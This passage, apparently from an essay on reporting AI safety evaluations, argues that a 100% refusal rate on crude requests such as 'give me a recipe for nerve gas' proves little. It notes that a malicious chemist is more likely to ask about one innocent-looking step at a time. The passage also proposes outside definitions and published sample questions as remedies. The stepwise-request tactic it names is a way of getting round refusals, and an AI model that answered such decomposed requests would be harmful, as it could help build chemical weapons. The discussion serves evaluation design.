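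Spot checks help less against statements that are true but trivial. The team with the chemistry model could write 400 crude variations on "give me a recipe for nerve gas" and truthfully report a 100% refusal rate. The files would let anyone repeat the test, and a government institute could confirm the count. But a chemist with bad intentions would be more likely to ask about one innocent-looking step at a time, and the team would have learned nothing about how the model responds to that.

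One remedy is to let someone other than the authors decide what counts. Regulators do this when they define a reportable crash, and the proposed report card for robots would do it by listing unsafe contact. Another remedy, which STREAM requires, is for authors to explain why their test resembles the threat. A reviewer without a chemistry degree may struggle to judge that explanation, but can still see that "give me a recipe for nerve gas" is an easy request to refuse. This is a good reason to require one sample question even when the other 399 have to stay secret.
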